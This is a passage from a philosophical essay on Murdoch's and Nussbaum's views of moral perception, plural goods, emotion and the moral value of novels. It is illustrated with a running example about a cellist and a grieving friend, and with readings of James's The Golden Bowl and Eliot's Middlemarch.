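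If only a few works have that capacity, it matters how we can tell which ones they are. Murdoch started from the judgement that Shakespeare is the greatest artist and looked for a theory to justify it. Wood calls this illogical, because Shakespeare then can't serve as a test of the theory. Her procedure is more defensible than Wood suggests, since people often build a theory from the clearest cases and then try it on others. But it leaves her with little to say to someone who disputes the clear cases, such as Tolstoy, her other model, who thought Shakespeare was overrated.

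Great art can mislead too. Any story gives events a comforting pattern, whereas human life is "chancy and incomplete". Murdoch called form the great consolation of love and its great temptation. Tragedy resists the temptation best, because it puts a finished form around lives that have none, but she thought even *Hamlet* looked second-rate beside *King Lear*. Readers can also misuse a good book. M, the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example, could read *Middlemarch* and identify with its finer spirits, pitying them for their vulgar relations.

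Brozzo and Hamilton think Murdoch was too hard on consolation, especially when she wrote that "almost everything that consoles us is a fake". They distinguish consoling art, which engages with the reader's troubles, from escapist entertainment, which has nothing to do with them. They also argue that entertainment can be truthful. P. G. Wodehouse's comic novel *Summer Lightning*, for example, includes Galahad Threepwood, whose misspent life lets him see through the prejudices of his class.

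They are right, since a widower who finds comfort in a truthful novel about grief hasn't deceived himself. But Murdoch's argument needs only the weaker claim that the wish for comfort tempts authors and readers to picture people falsely. She accepted that a sentimental novel can be a decent rest from one's troubles, though she added that *War and Peace* might be a better one.

### Learning Russian

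Plato thought that the *technai*, the sciences, crafts and intellectual disciplines, had a part in moral training, but that poetry did not. Murdoch agreed with him about the *technai*. Her best-known example, which Turkis (2019) quotes, is learning Russian. The learner faces "an authoritative structure which commands my respect" and works towards a distant goal that she may never reach. An irregular verb stays irregular even if she would like it to be regular. Murdoch thought that the honesty and humility this takes prepare a student to be an honest and humble scholar, who isn't even tempted to suppress a fact that ruins his theory.

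Murdoch described the language as something that her consciousness "cannot take over, swallow up, deny or make unreal". In her novel *The Bell* (1958), the unhappy Dora Greenfield looks at some paintings and finds in them "something which her consciousness could not wretchedly devour". The descriptions are so alike that Murdoch probably thought a picture and a foreign grammar could have the same effect. She said that her theory applied to making a vase as much as to writing a novel. *Iris Murdoch and the Varieties of Virtue Ethics* (Banicki, 2023) opens with a sentence of hers that puts intellectual disciplines beside the enjoyment of art and nature, as places where we find we can forget ourselves and "perceive justly".

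Novels still have an advantage over learning a language. Studying Russian may quiet the self for a while, but it doesn't show the learner what it is like to be another person, and someone who is humble about Russian verbs can still be contemptuous of Russians. Murdoch held that art is more edifying than nature partly because some of the arts are directly about human affairs. She thought the most important thing a novel can reveal is "that other people exist".

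But plays reveal this too, and Murdoch ranked tragedy above the novel. She came closest to a stronger claim when she wrote that art is the only context in which many of us can contemplate the human condition. She was writing about art in general, though, including the paintings of Titian and Velázquez, and about many people rather than everyone. Contemplating the human condition is also quite different from noticing that one colleague has gone quiet at lunch. So for Murdoch, reading novels is one good exercise among several. This supports the weak version of the third premise, that some novels help, but gives no reason to accept the strong version, that nothing else could.

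## Nussbaum on perceiving particulars

Murdoch explained what stops people from seeing one another, but she wrote less about how someone who sees well should use rules or choose between two things that both matter. Nussbaum, who regards Murdoch as an ally, takes her detailed answer to both questions from Aristotle. She sets it out in *The Discernment of Perception* (Nussbaum, 1995), an essay that also appears in her book *Love's Knowledge* (1990). In the book's introduction, she describes perception as the ability to "discern, acutely and responsively, the salient features of one's particular situation". This *perception of particulars*, her version of perceptiveness, uses intellect, imagination and feeling together.

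In *Literature and Ethical Theory*, Nussbaum lists the four main claims of a theory that gives perceiving particulars a special place in ethics. Besides that claim, the theory holds that ultimate goods are plural and no single scale measures them all, and that emotions contribute to ethical understanding. It is also about the whole course of a person's life, not only her moments of choice.

One example illustrates all of these points. Clara, a cellist, is playing in a concert with her quartet tonight. In the afternoon her old friend Ben, whose brother died in March, phones to ask what she is doing this evening and says he's fine.

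### Goods without a common scale

Plato hoped that rational choice could become a kind of measurement. Hard choices would then be less bewildering. Temptation would also be weaker, because a tempting option would turn out to offer only less of what the better one offers.

Nussbaum divides this idea into separate claims. One, which she calls Metricity, is that in every choice the options contain different amounts of some one value, and a rational person compares the amounts. Singleness adds that this value is the same in all choices. Consequentialism adds that actions matter only for the good results they produce. Someone who accepted all three would tell Clara to work out whether the concert or a visit to Ben would produce more of that single value, which is usually said to be pleasure.

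Aristotle denied that pleasure could be a common measure of value. The pleasure of playing the cello belongs to that activity, much as the bloom on a healthy young person's cheeks belongs to health, and nobody can pursue it separately. He also thought people would want to see, remember and know things even if they got no pleasure from it. Nussbaum extends the argument to any common measure with the example of Clara, who is choosing between playing music and helping a friend. If Clara measures both by what they contribute to music, she misunderstands friendship, and vice versa. If she uses some further standard, such as efficiency, she misunderstands both. Philosophy Now's article on Nussbaum's book *Love's Knowledge* quotes her as adding that there is "not even a small plurality of such measures".

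This argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who believes in a common measure, since it assumes that music and friendship are valuable in different ways. An economist could also reply that he needs only Clara's ranking of her options, whatever her reasons, and not a measure of their value.

Nussbaum's answer to the economist is stronger. Clara can learn from a ranking what to do, but not what she gives up by doing it. In Greek tragedy, Agamemnon must either sacrifice his daughter or commit an impiety that will bring death to everyone involved, including her. Nussbaum thinks it was hardly in doubt which option ranked higher, and that his mistake was to suppose that this left nothing more to think about. She makes the same point about President Truman. Even if bombing Hiroshima was the best choice he had, it matters whether he made it with untroubled confidence, or with remorse and a conviction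 that he owed whatever reparation was possible. Likewise, even if Clara is right to play the concert, she still owes Ben a visit tomorrow.

R. M. Hare, Murdoch's old opponent, replied that ordinary people do well to feel such regrets, but that an ideal reasoner, whom he called the archangel, would see that the dilemma disappears on reflection. Nussbaum says that rising above a human problem doesn't solve it. She is right at least that Ben has lost something if Clara plays, however well Clara reasons.

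### The priority of the particular

Even if goods are plural, a rule could still govern each of them, so Nussbaum needs a separate argument about rules. Her thesis, the *priority of the particular*, is that a judgement about a concrete case can correct general rules and is not simply derived from them. On her view, a rule summarises good judgements people made in earlier cases. It has authority only if it is correct, and it is correct only if it does "not err with regard to the particulars".

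Suppose Clara has always followed the rule that a musician doesn't pull out on the day of a concert. If she listens carefully to Ben and judges that she should pull out tonight, then on Nussbaum's view this may show that the rule is wrong, or that it has an exception nobody had thought of. Only a good judgement can show this, and Clara's probably isn't good if she has been looking for an excuse to miss the concert.

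Aristotle compared good judgement to a flexible metal strip that builders on the island of Lesbos used to measure curved stone. The strip "adapts itself to the shape of the stone", so it can measure a fluted column where a straight ruler can't. Nussbaum finds three reasons why a fixed rule may not fit a particular case.

The situation may have *new features* that existing rules don't cover, because people make rules from the cases they have met. For example, a rule of medical confidentiality written before genetic testing existed wouldn't tell doctors whether to warn a patient's sister about an inherited disease. They could write a better rule afterwards, but someone would first have to decide about the sister without it.

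What is right may also *depend on context*. Aristotle says that nobody can define how to tell a joke well, because different people find different things funny or offensive. A manual of jokes would leave out most of the skill, which lies in responding to the audience, and a speaker who stuck to the manual would stop watching them.

Someone could try to write all the context into the rule, so Nussbaum distinguishes a *general* rule, which covers many cases by leaving out their details, from a *universal* one, which covers every relevantly similar case but can be very detailed. Aristotle's example is Milo, a wrestler whose diet has to suit his size, training and aims. "Anyone exactly like Milo in all these respects should eat this much" is universal and may be true, but it probably applies to one man, and nobody could have written it before studying him. Nussbaum can agree with Hare that moral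 principles can be very specific, because a rule like this can't prepare people for cases they haven't yet seen, which is what they want rules for.

Her remaining reason is the *irreplaceable individual*. Clara cares about Ben himself and the twenty years they have known each other. She wouldn't owe a stranger an evening just because he had all of Ben's qualities. Nussbaum concludes that in love and friendship even a very detailed universal rule can miss what matters, because part of it is unrepeatable. This seems too strong. "Stand by your old friends" applies to Ben and not to the stranger, because only Ben is an old friend of Clara's. The rule doesn't specify what standing by Ben involves tonight, but that is a matter of context.

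### Improvising within a role

Nussbaum still keeps rules, for several reasons. Young people need them until they have enough experience to judge for themselves. Anyone may need them when there is no time to think or when self-interest is likely to distort their judgement. The risk of such distortion was Aristotle's main reason for preferring the rule of law to rule by decree. Experienced people also use rules as a provisional guide to what to look for in a new situation. General words are indispensable too. Clara couldn't understand how she should respond to Ben's call if she thought of him only as Ben and never as a friend or as someone who has lost a brother.

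Nussbaum compares Maggie Verver, the heroine of Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, to an actress who has to improvise her role. Such an actress has no script, but she isn't free to say whatever she likes, because her character has a history and has made promises, and she must respond to what the other actors have just said. She has to listen to them more closely than she would if she had a script. Clara's promises and friendships limit what she can say to Ben in much the same way, without settling what she should say. Nussbaum makes a related point about jazz, where a musician could play a solo from a written score but seems to have little reason to.

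Loveless, in a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, argues that Nussbaum's view has an awkward consequence. If people shouldn't rely on standards they formulated in advance, they make a mistake whenever they judge an act wrong because it is unfair. They should first consider everything for and against it in the circumstances. Yet someone who finds out that an examiner sold the exam questions doesn't need to look further. Nussbaum can reply that a summary of past judgements may be extremely reliable, and that "unfair" summarises a great many. Her thesis requires only that people be ready to look again when a case gives them reason to.

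Nussbaum thinks we need to know much of a person's life to understand her choice, just as an improvising actress has to know what has happened earlier in the play. An apology from someone who has apologised for the same thing every month for ten years is hardly the same act as a first apology. If Clara has never put a concert ahead of a friend, playing tonight may be a reasonable choice in a hard case. If she has done so for twenty years, playing tonight continues a habit, and she might ask whether she still has the friendships she thinks she has. Nussbaum counts such questions as part of practical reasoning, which includes asking what friendship is and whether a life without it would be complete, as well as working out how to get what one already wants.

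### What feeling adds

Nussbaum thinks Aristotle was right to give the passions a central place, while Kant and the utilitarians distrusted them as guides to action. On his account, an emotion combines belief with feeling, is about something, and can be educated. Fear, for example, includes the belief that something bad may happen, so it can be reasonable or unreasonable and can change with new evidence. Imagination here means the ability to perceive a thing as something, such as hearing Ben's question about the evening as a request for company.

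Nussbaum claims, in part, that people often feel something is wrong before they can say what it is. Clara feels uneasy while Ben is still saying that he's fine, and only later works out that he never phones in the afternoon. Few people would deny this, but Nussbaum also thinks that feeling is part of recognising someone's situation, so a person without it doesn't fully know what has happened, even if all his beliefs are true.

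Ben's flatmate, Tom, can tell you when and how Ben's brother died, that Ben hasn't slept properly since, and that the brothers had planned to go to a festival in July. One evening he cheerfully asks Ben whether he is going to sell the spare ticket. Nussbaum would say that Tom can repeat the facts but has not taken in what they mean. Aristotle described people like this, who say the right things as a beginner recites a proof or an actor speaks his lines.

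Aristotle was discussing people who do what they know to be wrong. Socrates had said that this is impossible and that such people must be ignorant. Aristotle criticised him for saying so, but then also explained the behaviour as a failure of knowledge, which has puzzled his readers. Nussbaum's reading removes much of the puzzle. A man having an affair knows that he is being unfaithful, and may plan the affair carefully. But he avoids facing what it means for his wife and for himself, and on Nussbaum's account facing it would involve feeling something.

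A simpler explanation, however, is that Tom knows the facts but fails to use them when he thinks about the ticket. In that case the brother's death wasn't morally salient to him at that moment, and more feeling might only have helped him remember it. For a fairer test, suppose Tom never makes such mistakes. He quietly returns the ticket, cooks dinner and keeps the evening of the brother's birthday free, but he feels nothing. Does he still fail to see something?

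In *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, a later version of her view, Nussbaum says that emotions ascribe great importance to things and people outside our control. On this view, this second Tom lacks a grasp of how much the death matters. But he may sincerely believe that it is the worst thing that has ever happened to Ben, and act on that belief every day. To keep this answer, Nussbaum has to say that believing this isn't the same as taking it in.

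Nussbaum is convincing about a person's own losses. If a widow arranges the funeral calmly, then lays two places for supper and says that it hasn't sunk in yet, she is describing a gap in her knowledge. Nussbaum also mentions the narrator of Proust's novel, who studies his heart systematically and concludes that he no longer loves Albertine, then learns from the pain of losing her that he was wrong.

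Nussbaum is less convincing about other people's losses. At the end of a long shift, a nurse may feel very little for a bereaved family and still see exactly what they need, while a tearful visitor sees only his own distress. Nussbaum could answer that the nurse is drawing on her feelings for earlier families and on her own griefs. That is plausible, but it supports only the weaker claim that people need feeling to learn what grief is, not that they need it every time they recognise it. This doesn't affect Nussbaum's other point about the second Tom. Aristotle held that it is better to help a friend with love and sympathy than without them, and most people in Ben's position would agree.

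### Whether perception needs principles

Hole (2010), in *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular*, argues that Nussbaum's account of rules faces a dilemma. He starts from Aristotle's practical syllogism, a pattern of reasoning that runs from a general premise and a particular one to an action. For example, Milo believes that he should eat the right kind of food, sees that the white meat on a buffet is the right kind, and takes some. Hole asks whether Milo perceives only the particular fact, without any inference, or perceives that the meat falls under his principle, through an inference so habitual that he no longer notices making it.

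Nussbaum calls perception "non-inferential", so she appears to accept the first answer. Hole thinks this commits her to a form of intuitionism. Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, reports a standard definition of this position, on which people's perceptual experiences can justify their moral beliefs without inference. Hole objects that Nussbaum never explains how perceptual experiences could do this. If Milo sees the white meat as the right choice, and another man just like him sees a doughnut as the right choice, neither has a principled way to criticise the other. Milo also seems to need a principle to know what to look for at the buffet. And a parent who doesn't want her child to take a neighbour's flowers tells her that stealing is wrong, not merely that it would be wrong this time.

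If perception does involve inference, these problems are less serious, but the particular seems to lose its priority. Milo perceives the principle and the particular together, so neither comes first. Kantians and utilitarians can agree that people need to be perceptive to apply their principles, so Nussbaum would be telling them nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes an argument that also gives principles a role. An act is wrong because of its other features, such as the pain it causes, so a good judge who has noticed those features must still infer from them that it is wrong, and she seems to need principles to do so.

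Hole advises Nussbaum to accept that perception involves inference and to give up the priority of the particular. He thinks she would lose little, because novels could still enrich people's moral understanding.

She has a better reply. She can accept the inference and still give particular judgements priority over rules. Hole treats priority mostly as a question of what a person perceives first, but when Nussbaum calls rules summaries of good judgements, she means that we can correct a rule in light of a judgement, not the reverse. A radiologist reads scans using principles she learned at medical school, yet what she sees in enough scans may show that one of those principles is false. Likewise, Clara may notice Ben's need only because she learned long ago to look out for people who are grieving, yet her judgement about him may still give her reason to correct her rule about concerts. This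 thesis isn't trivial, because a strict utilitarian wouldn't give up the principle of utility over a judgement about Ben.

The same reply deals with Hole's worry that Nussbaum can't forbid anything absolutely, even abusing children for pleasure. A rule that is open to correction by particular cases may still turn out to be right in all of them.

But to give this reply, Nussbaum would have to withdraw or restrict her statement that perception is non-inferential. She also can't say that perception is entirely inferential, because then only another rule could correct a rule, and looking closely at Ben would only supply facts to apply it to. At some point Clara has to take a step that no rule dictates, and Nussbaum still has to explain why anyone should trust that step.

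Hole's own account has a similar gap. In his main example, someone's spouse has cooked a disgusting dinner and asks how it was. Rules of honesty and kindness both apply, and the virtuous person satisfies both by praising a side dish the cook is especially proud of. But the rules don't specify this answer, so she has to see for herself that it is the right thing to say. Hole grants in a footnote that knowing how to apply a principle may rest on intuition. He thinks the problem is worse for Nussbaum, because people who have principles can at least use them to check one another's intuitions.

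### McDowell on reliable sensitivity

The philosopher John McDowell, whom Nussbaum names as another ally, offered the kind of explanation she needs. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979) he described a kind person as someone who is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires in a situation. He thought this sensitivity was a sort of perceptual ability that gives her knowledge. A piano tuner, for example, hears that a string is flat without inferring it, and we say he knows it because he has a trained ear and is nearly always right.

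Hole objects to Nussbaum by quoting McDowell's remark that a view of this sort turns our knowledge of value into "mere mystification". But McDowell was attacking the narrower idea that people detect values as they detect shapes, which would be there whatever human beings were like. He thought values were more like colours. People can see that a ripe tomato really is red, though nobody could explain what red is without mentioning how things look to us.

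McDowell also denied that rules would give moral judgement a firmer foundation, using an argument from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two, and the pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, 1004 and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can give him another rule for applying the first one, but he may misapply that as well. Other people write 1002 because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and no rule supplies that sense. If arithmetic depends on an ability that nobody can fully put into rules, ethics is not especially suspect for depending on one too.

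McDowell and Nussbaum disagree about what happens to the reasons a person doesn't act on in a hard choice. For McDowell, when a virtuous person sees clearly what a situation requires, the reasons against it are silenced rather than outweighed, so they no longer count as reasons for her at all. If Clara sees that she must go to Ben, the concert gives her no reason to stay. Nussbaum would say that the concert still matters, and that Clara has let down three other musicians. Nussbaum's view is closer to ordinary experience, since Clara will surely want to apologise to them.

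Both philosophers need some way to tell who is reliable. An electronic meter can confirm that the tuner was right about the string. Clara can check part of her judgement in a similar way. If she suspects that Ben isn't fine, she can find out, and over the years she will learn how good she is at telling. But she has no such check for her judgement that Ben mattered more tonight than the quartet. Nussbaum's standard for that, in *The Fragility of Goodness* (2001), is the person of practical wisdom, who judges from long and broad experience of human life. However, two people who disagree about whether Clara should have missed the concert may well disagree about who is wise.

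## Nussbaum on why the form of the novel matters

Nussbaum holds that philosophical prose can't do justice to Aristotle's view that discernment rests with perception, though Aristotle stated it in a few dry lines and she has defended it in philosophical essays. She thinks a style of writing conveys claims of its own, and that only an attentively written narrative can fittingly state some truths about how to live.

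Nussbaum developed this view mostly by reading one novel, Henry James's *The Golden Bowl* (1904). In "Flawed Crystals", which she presented in 1980 and published in 1983, she argued that the novel is itself a major work of moral philosophy. In "Finely Aware and Richly Responsible" (1985), she examined what the characters come to know in a single conversation from the novel. By 2003 she was putting more weight on the reader, writing that a novel by James "does not simply represent ethical deliberation, it incites it".

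### Style as a claim

Suppose the personnel department wrote a report of the office lunch: "The manager told a story about a new colleague's presentation. Everyone present laughed, including the colleague." Both sentences are true, but the style implies that what matters about a lunch is what any witness could confirm, which would probably exclude a detail like a late laugh.

Nussbaum makes a similar complaint about the usual prose of philosophy. Philosophy Now quotes her as calling it "remarkably flat and lacking in wonder". If an author uses such prose to argue that feeling is part of understanding, she gives her readers no chance to understand anything through feeling.

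One of Nussbaum's examples comes from James's *The Ambassadors* (1903). Mrs Newsome, a rich American widow, has sent her fiancé, Lambert Strether, to bring her son home from Paris. She lives by fixed principles, and her sentences are crisp and, in Strether's word, "pat". Strether grows less sure of what he ought to do, and he talks slowly, with many pauses. Singleton, in *Henry James*, reports Nussbaum's view that if characters like Mrs Newsome had described the events, the result would not have been a novel. Nussbaum reads Mrs Newsome as a comic but serious portrait of Kantian morality. The portrait is hardly impartial, since Mrs Newsome never appears in person and readers know her mainly through Strether, who is drifting away from her.

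Nussbaum put the general thesis most strongly in *Love's Knowledge*: "Literary form is not separable from philosophical content." She rejected the milder view there that abstract prose can state the truths adequately and stories only get them across better to some readers. Singleton notices that she seemed to claim less in 1998, when she replied to Posner. She then held that novels were necessary to investigate Aristotle's view "fully and fairly" and to feel its force, but allowed that people could probably study Kantian and utilitarian ethics completely in abstract texts.

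The milder view is easier to believe. A surgeon can write a calm manual about painful operations without implying that pain doesn't matter, and Aristotle was able to state his view about perception in a sentence. But someone can understand that sentence and still have little idea what living by it would involve.

### Maggie and her father in the park

Maggie Verver, the heroine of *The Golden Bowl*, is the daughter of Adam, a widowed American millionaire who collects art. She marries Amerigo, an Italian prince with no money. She doesn't know that he and her friend Charlotte were once in love but too poor to marry. Worried that her marriage has left her father lonely, Maggie encourages him to marry Charlotte. Father and daughter still spend so much time together that Amerigo and Charlotte become lovers. Maggie slowly finds out. She wants her husband back, but without a scandal and without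 letting her father know that anything has hurt her.

In the second half of the novel, Maggie and Adam sit on a bench in the park of his English country house. Maggie believes that her father suspects the affair and is watching her to find out whether she does too. If she names her husband, Adam will know for certain, so they talk about whether they have been selfish. Maggie says that people are more jealous the more they love, but that anyone who loves in the deepest way is "beyond everything". A little later she tells Adam that he has been her victim, and that she sacrifices him "to everything and to every one". He replies that when she talks like that, she makes him wish he had gone back to American City, the town in the United States where he plans to build a museum. He adds that it might be the best place for him and Charlotte, then smiles and says that if she says much more, they will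 go.

Maggie understands that he is offering to leave for good and take Charlotte with him. She accepts by joking back. They tell each other that they believe in each other more than in anyone else, and he holds her for a long time.

Adam guesses that his daughter Maggie's marriage is in danger and offers to take his wife to America, and Maggie lets him. This summary leaves out how he makes the offer. He puts it as a playful threat, so that Maggie doesn't have to ask for anything, thank him or admit that she needs it. If he had said, "I will give up living near you to save your marriage," he would have made the same sacrifice but left her indebted to him. He would also have broken the silence that protects them both, which James compares to "an exquisite tissue" that will tear if either breathes too hard.

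The summary also makes the scene more certain than it is. James never confirms how much Adam knows. The reader has only Maggie's interpretation of a smile, a hesitation and a hand adjusting an eyeglass, and Maggie badly wants to believe that her father is strong and generous. Readers have to decide whether she is right. This is probably the clearest way the novel incites deliberation, though elsewhere in the scene James does much of the deliberating for readers by describing Maggie's thoughts at length.

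### What Adam knows about his daughter

As Maggie speaks of her love, Adam pictures her as a creature floating and shining in a warm summer sea, "cradled upon depths, buoyant among dangers", though James writes only that something like this image "might have been" in his mind. Adam's own bathing days are over, but he can still sit within sight of the water and enjoy the splashing. He reflects that without him, perhaps none of it would have happened. Earlier in the novel, he compared Maggie to a slim antique statue, the kind of thing he might have bought, but now he sees her as alive and moving, a grown woman with a passion for someone else.

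Nussbaum regards this picture as itself a piece of moral knowledge. In a passage that Singleton quotes, she describes such knowledge as "seeing a complex, concrete reality in a highly lucid and richly responsive way". Adam's daughter Maggie is married and has a son, and he has known for years that she is an adult. On Nussbaum's reading, he hadn't taken this in until he could picture her like this and feel both pride and loss. She adds that picturing and feeling of this kind have a moral value beyond that of the acts they lead to. If Adam had taken Charlotte to America while still thinking of Maggie as his little girl, he would have made the same move without emotionally letting her go.

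Adam's picture of Maggie is loving and detailed, but false in one important respect. In the picture she can't be afraid and can't sink except in play, but she is terrified for much of the conversation, holding her breath and feeling as if she might lose her balance. His thought that she owes him her happiness is also a little self-satisfied. Nussbaum could answer that Adam shows what he knows by what he does next, since a joke that lets Maggie say nothing is just what a frightened person needs. That is a good answer, but it means his tact is better evidence of what he knows than his picture is.

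If a critic could explain all this in plain prose, the truth wouldn't need James's form. Nussbaum saw this problem. In the 1985 essay she asked her readers to suppose that she had quoted the whole chapter, and even the whole novel, because a paraphrase that lost nothing would refute her. Her argument only requires that a paraphrase lose something. A summary can include the joke, the sea and the fear, but it gets longer with each addition, and it has to state what each detail is for. Readers learn something about Adam when they are told that he jokes "in order to spare her", but if they work it out from the joke, they also practise noticing such things.

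### When love looks away

Nussbaum opens her 2003 article with two scenes from the next chapter. In the first, Charlotte, who senses that her husband means to take her away but doesn't dare to ask, shows neighbours round the family's art collection. They hear a confident lecture on porcelain, but Maggie hears something "like the shriek of a soul in pain", and sees tears in her father's eyes before he turns away. In the second, Amerigo has gone to London, supposedly to arrange some books. At dawn Maggie imagines him smoking on a sofa in the shuttered house there, to get away from Charlotte's voice. She kneels at her window and covers her eyes against "the full glare" of seeing that he means to wait at her side, whatever happens.

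Maggie does much the same on the last page, after Adam and Charlotte have left. Amerigo comes to her, and she is horrified to realise that he may think she is waiting for a confession. She would be ashamed to hear one, and it would come at Charlotte's expense. So she says only that Charlotte is splendid. He answers that he sees nothing but her, and she hides her face against his chest, out of "pity and dread" of what is in his eyes.

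These scenes complicate the view that a good person sees as much as possible. A passage of "Flawed Crystals", quoted in Maitzen's *Martha Nussbaum and the Moral Life of Middlemarch* (2006), describes such an ideal, which includes the advice "Never for a moment close your eyes". Maggie's behaviour made Nussbaum qualify it. In 2003, Nussbaum writes that love "requires us not to see too much", and she calls Maggie's gesture merciful. A wife who made her husband account for every lie would know more about him, but she might end the marriage by doing so.

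Maggie's not looking is quite different from Peter's failure to notice anything at the lunch, because she knows exactly what would humiliate Amerigo and therefore where not to look. She couldn't show this kind of mercy without being perceptive.

But looking away is also convenient. When Maggie hides her face from Amerigo, she mainly protects him. She is less merciful to Charlotte. She pictures Adam leading Charlotte by a silken halter round her neck and pities her, but does nothing to stop it because she needs Charlotte to leave. James lets Maggie see all this, so she can't claim ignorance. Nussbaum has no rule for telling mercy from convenience, and on her view there couldn't be a complete one, but it helps to ask whom the looking away protects.

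Singleton also doubts whether Maggie chooses well at all. When Charlotte asks whether Maggie has anything against her, Maggie lies and says no, partly to keep up a false harmony. Maggie is also jealous of Charlotte's place in Adam's life. For Aristotle, a choice is good only if it comes from a firm and virtuous character, and Singleton finds no evidence that Maggie has one.

Nussbaum thinks readers can take a "direction of thought" from Maggie, but she doesn't want them to copy Maggie's decisions. One such direction is that daughters should be as sensitive to their fathers' characters and histories as Maggie is to Adam's. Singleton objects that if the lesson is only to pay careful attention, nobody needs a novel to learn it. Readers can learn that advice without a novel, but they still need something to practise on, just as a piano student who knows she should play evenly still needs a piece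 like a Bach prelude to practise.

A harder objection is that novels differ from life. Nussbaum thinks readers of a novel have an advantage because they are free of the "vulgar heat" of their own jealousies, can draw on more experience than their own lives supply, and can discuss the same case with friends. Singleton answers that people making real decisions are involved in them and seldom have the leisure of James's characters. A novel also gives readers one author's idea of how everyone feels, whereas in life people can ask, as Anna can by talking to the new colleague at the lunch.

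### The case for Middlemarch

Maitzen accepts that a novel's form carries moral content, and argues from this that Nussbaum chose the wrong novelist. Nussbaum praises James for giving up the all-knowing narrator's position and getting down among his characters, and points to his frequent use of "we". Maitzen thinks James controls everything as firmly as any Victorian novelist but hides it. He confines readers to one character's point of view at a time, which gives them little to judge that character by. For example, he tells the second half of *The Golden Bowl* mostly from Maggie's point of view, and readers never learn what the lecture on porcelain was like for Charlotte.

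Maitzen also finds the ideal consciousness in James elitist and inert. James's late prose is so hard that many readers give up, which fits badly with Nussbaum's wish for books that people can read together as friends. And a person who values perceiving more than deciding may never decide. Maitzen quotes the critic Geoffrey Harpham's remark that without decision "ethics would be condemned to dithering".

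Nussbaum prefers *Middlemarch*, whose narrator guides readers openly. In one passage, the narrator describes a polished steel surface covered in scratches that run in every direction. If someone holds a candle to it, the scratches seem to form circles around the flame. The narrator explains that the candle is a person's egoism, which makes events seem to arrange themselves around that person. The narrator applies this to "any person now absent", and to Rosamond Vincy in particular, but readers who have just imagined the circles will find it hard to believe it doesn't apply to them too.

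Maitzen's best example comes from the chapter in which Casaubon learns that his heart may soon fail. Readers first watch him from a distance, as a black figure pacing under the yew trees. The narrator then describes the commonplace "We must all die" turning into "I must die—and soon". As the pronoun changes from "he" to "we" to "I", the reader moves from observing a disagreeable man to sharing his fear. For Maitzen, the novel's moral philosophy is this movement into another person's point of view, which a treatise could recommend but couldn't make readers carry out.

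The charge of inertia is unfair to Maggie, who gets nearly everything she wants by acting on what she notices. It fits the novel better, since James never settles whether she did right. But readers still judge, and Maitzen herself mentions that they have argued for a century about who in the book is good. The charge of elitism is harder to answer, because the Ververs have plenty of free time and can solve a family crisis by moving to another continent. Most parents who let a grown child go do it at home, in a few words, and some do it as well as Adam.

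Nussbaum could give up her preference for James without giving up her thesis that form matters. If a style can express a claim, different styles will suit different truths. James's sentences are good at conveying what it is like not to know how much another person knows. George Eliot's narrator is better at making readers discover that someone they had dismissed has a life of his own. Maitzen's argument therefore supports Nussbaum's thesis, and weakens only the idea that this is a reason to prefer James.

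### Whether James belongs to Aristotle

According to Singleton, James could help a Kantian just as much. Kant also thought that applying principles takes judgement, which no further rule could replace. He asked, for instance, whether Curtius, the Roman who leapt to his death to save his city, committed suicide or acted heroically. Kant left people to judge how far to go in helping others. He counted active sympathy as a duty, and told his students that books refine our feelings. A Kantian reading *The Golden Bowl* could usefully ask whether Maggie's lie fails to respect Charlotte's humanity.

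Singleton is right that novels fit ethical views other than Aristotle's. The scene in the park is evidence that Adam needed perceptiveness to make his offer well. It isn't strong evidence for Nussbaum's further thesis, the priority of the particular, since a Kantian can admire Adam's tact and think he was applying a principle of respect. The general case for novels doesn't rely on that thesis.

Another objection, from Maitzen, is that the argument is circular, because Nussbaum arrives at James only after starting from him in her moral theory. Nussbaum partly concedes this. She says that reading James is valuable moral activity only if moral activity is roughly what Aristotle thought it was. A committed utilitarian has no reason independent of Aristotle's theory to look for ethical understanding in James, and is likely to agree with Mr Gradgrind, who runs a school devoted to facts in Dickens's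 *Hard Times*, that such books contain nothing but misunderstanding.

Nussbaum's reply depends on a method she finds in both the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, who was closer to Kant. People begin with their considered convictions and the theories they know, and test each against the other. Anyone who uses this method must consider the best version of every major theory, and Nussbaum thinks the best version of Aristotle's includes novels. So even a utilitarian has a reason to read James, to judge a rival theory fairly.

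This works for readers who haven't made up their minds. A reader may finish the scene in the park convinced that it mattered how Adam made his offer. She didn't need Aristotle to form that conviction, and every theory must either explain it or explain it away. But the test is easy to pass if Nussbaum picks only novelists who agree with her. A novel provides better evidence when it conflicts with the theory a reader brings to it. Maggie's closing her eyes is an example, because it counts against the ideal of seeing everything.

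### Whether novels need theory

The American philosopher Cora Diamond thinks that Nussbaum still grants too much to moral theory. They have argued about this since 1985, when the *Journal of Philosophy* printed a reply by Diamond directly after Nussbaum's essay (London Metropolitan University, *Martha Nussbaum's papers, 1972-1995*). Nussbaum wants to use James's work to help decide between competing theories. Diamond thinks the trouble starts earlier, with what philosophers count as ethics. Many assume that the facts of a case are obvious and only the choice is difficult, so they leave out the adventure of trying to see and describe the case truly. She calls this "obtuseness on principle", because their account of moral thinking leaves no room for the difference between noticing things and missing them.

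Nussbaum agrees with most of this, but replies that Diamond picks weak opponents and that Kant almost certainly didn't make this mistake. Diamond also quotes a more radical suggestion from the literary theorist Wolfgang Iser, that moral life is too fluid for any system. Nussbaum answers that a good theory should contain as much difficulty and mystery as a good account of life does. Novels, too, give life more shape than it has, yet nobody concludes that they can't illuminate it.

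She then strengthens the objection she finds in Diamond by asking why we should keep the theory if reading James and Dickens develops moral perception better than theory does.

One of her answers is that people always rely on theories, many of them poorly thought-out and taken from economics, astrology or what their parents believed about women. If philosophers withdrew, only these would remain. Giving *The Golden Bowl* to an official who thinks that every value has a price won't change his mind. Someone has to state what he is getting wrong. Theory also makes it harder for people to deceive themselves. A manager who asks an employee for sexual favours may sincerely feel that he respects women, but an explicit principle of equal treatment makes that belief harder to maintain.

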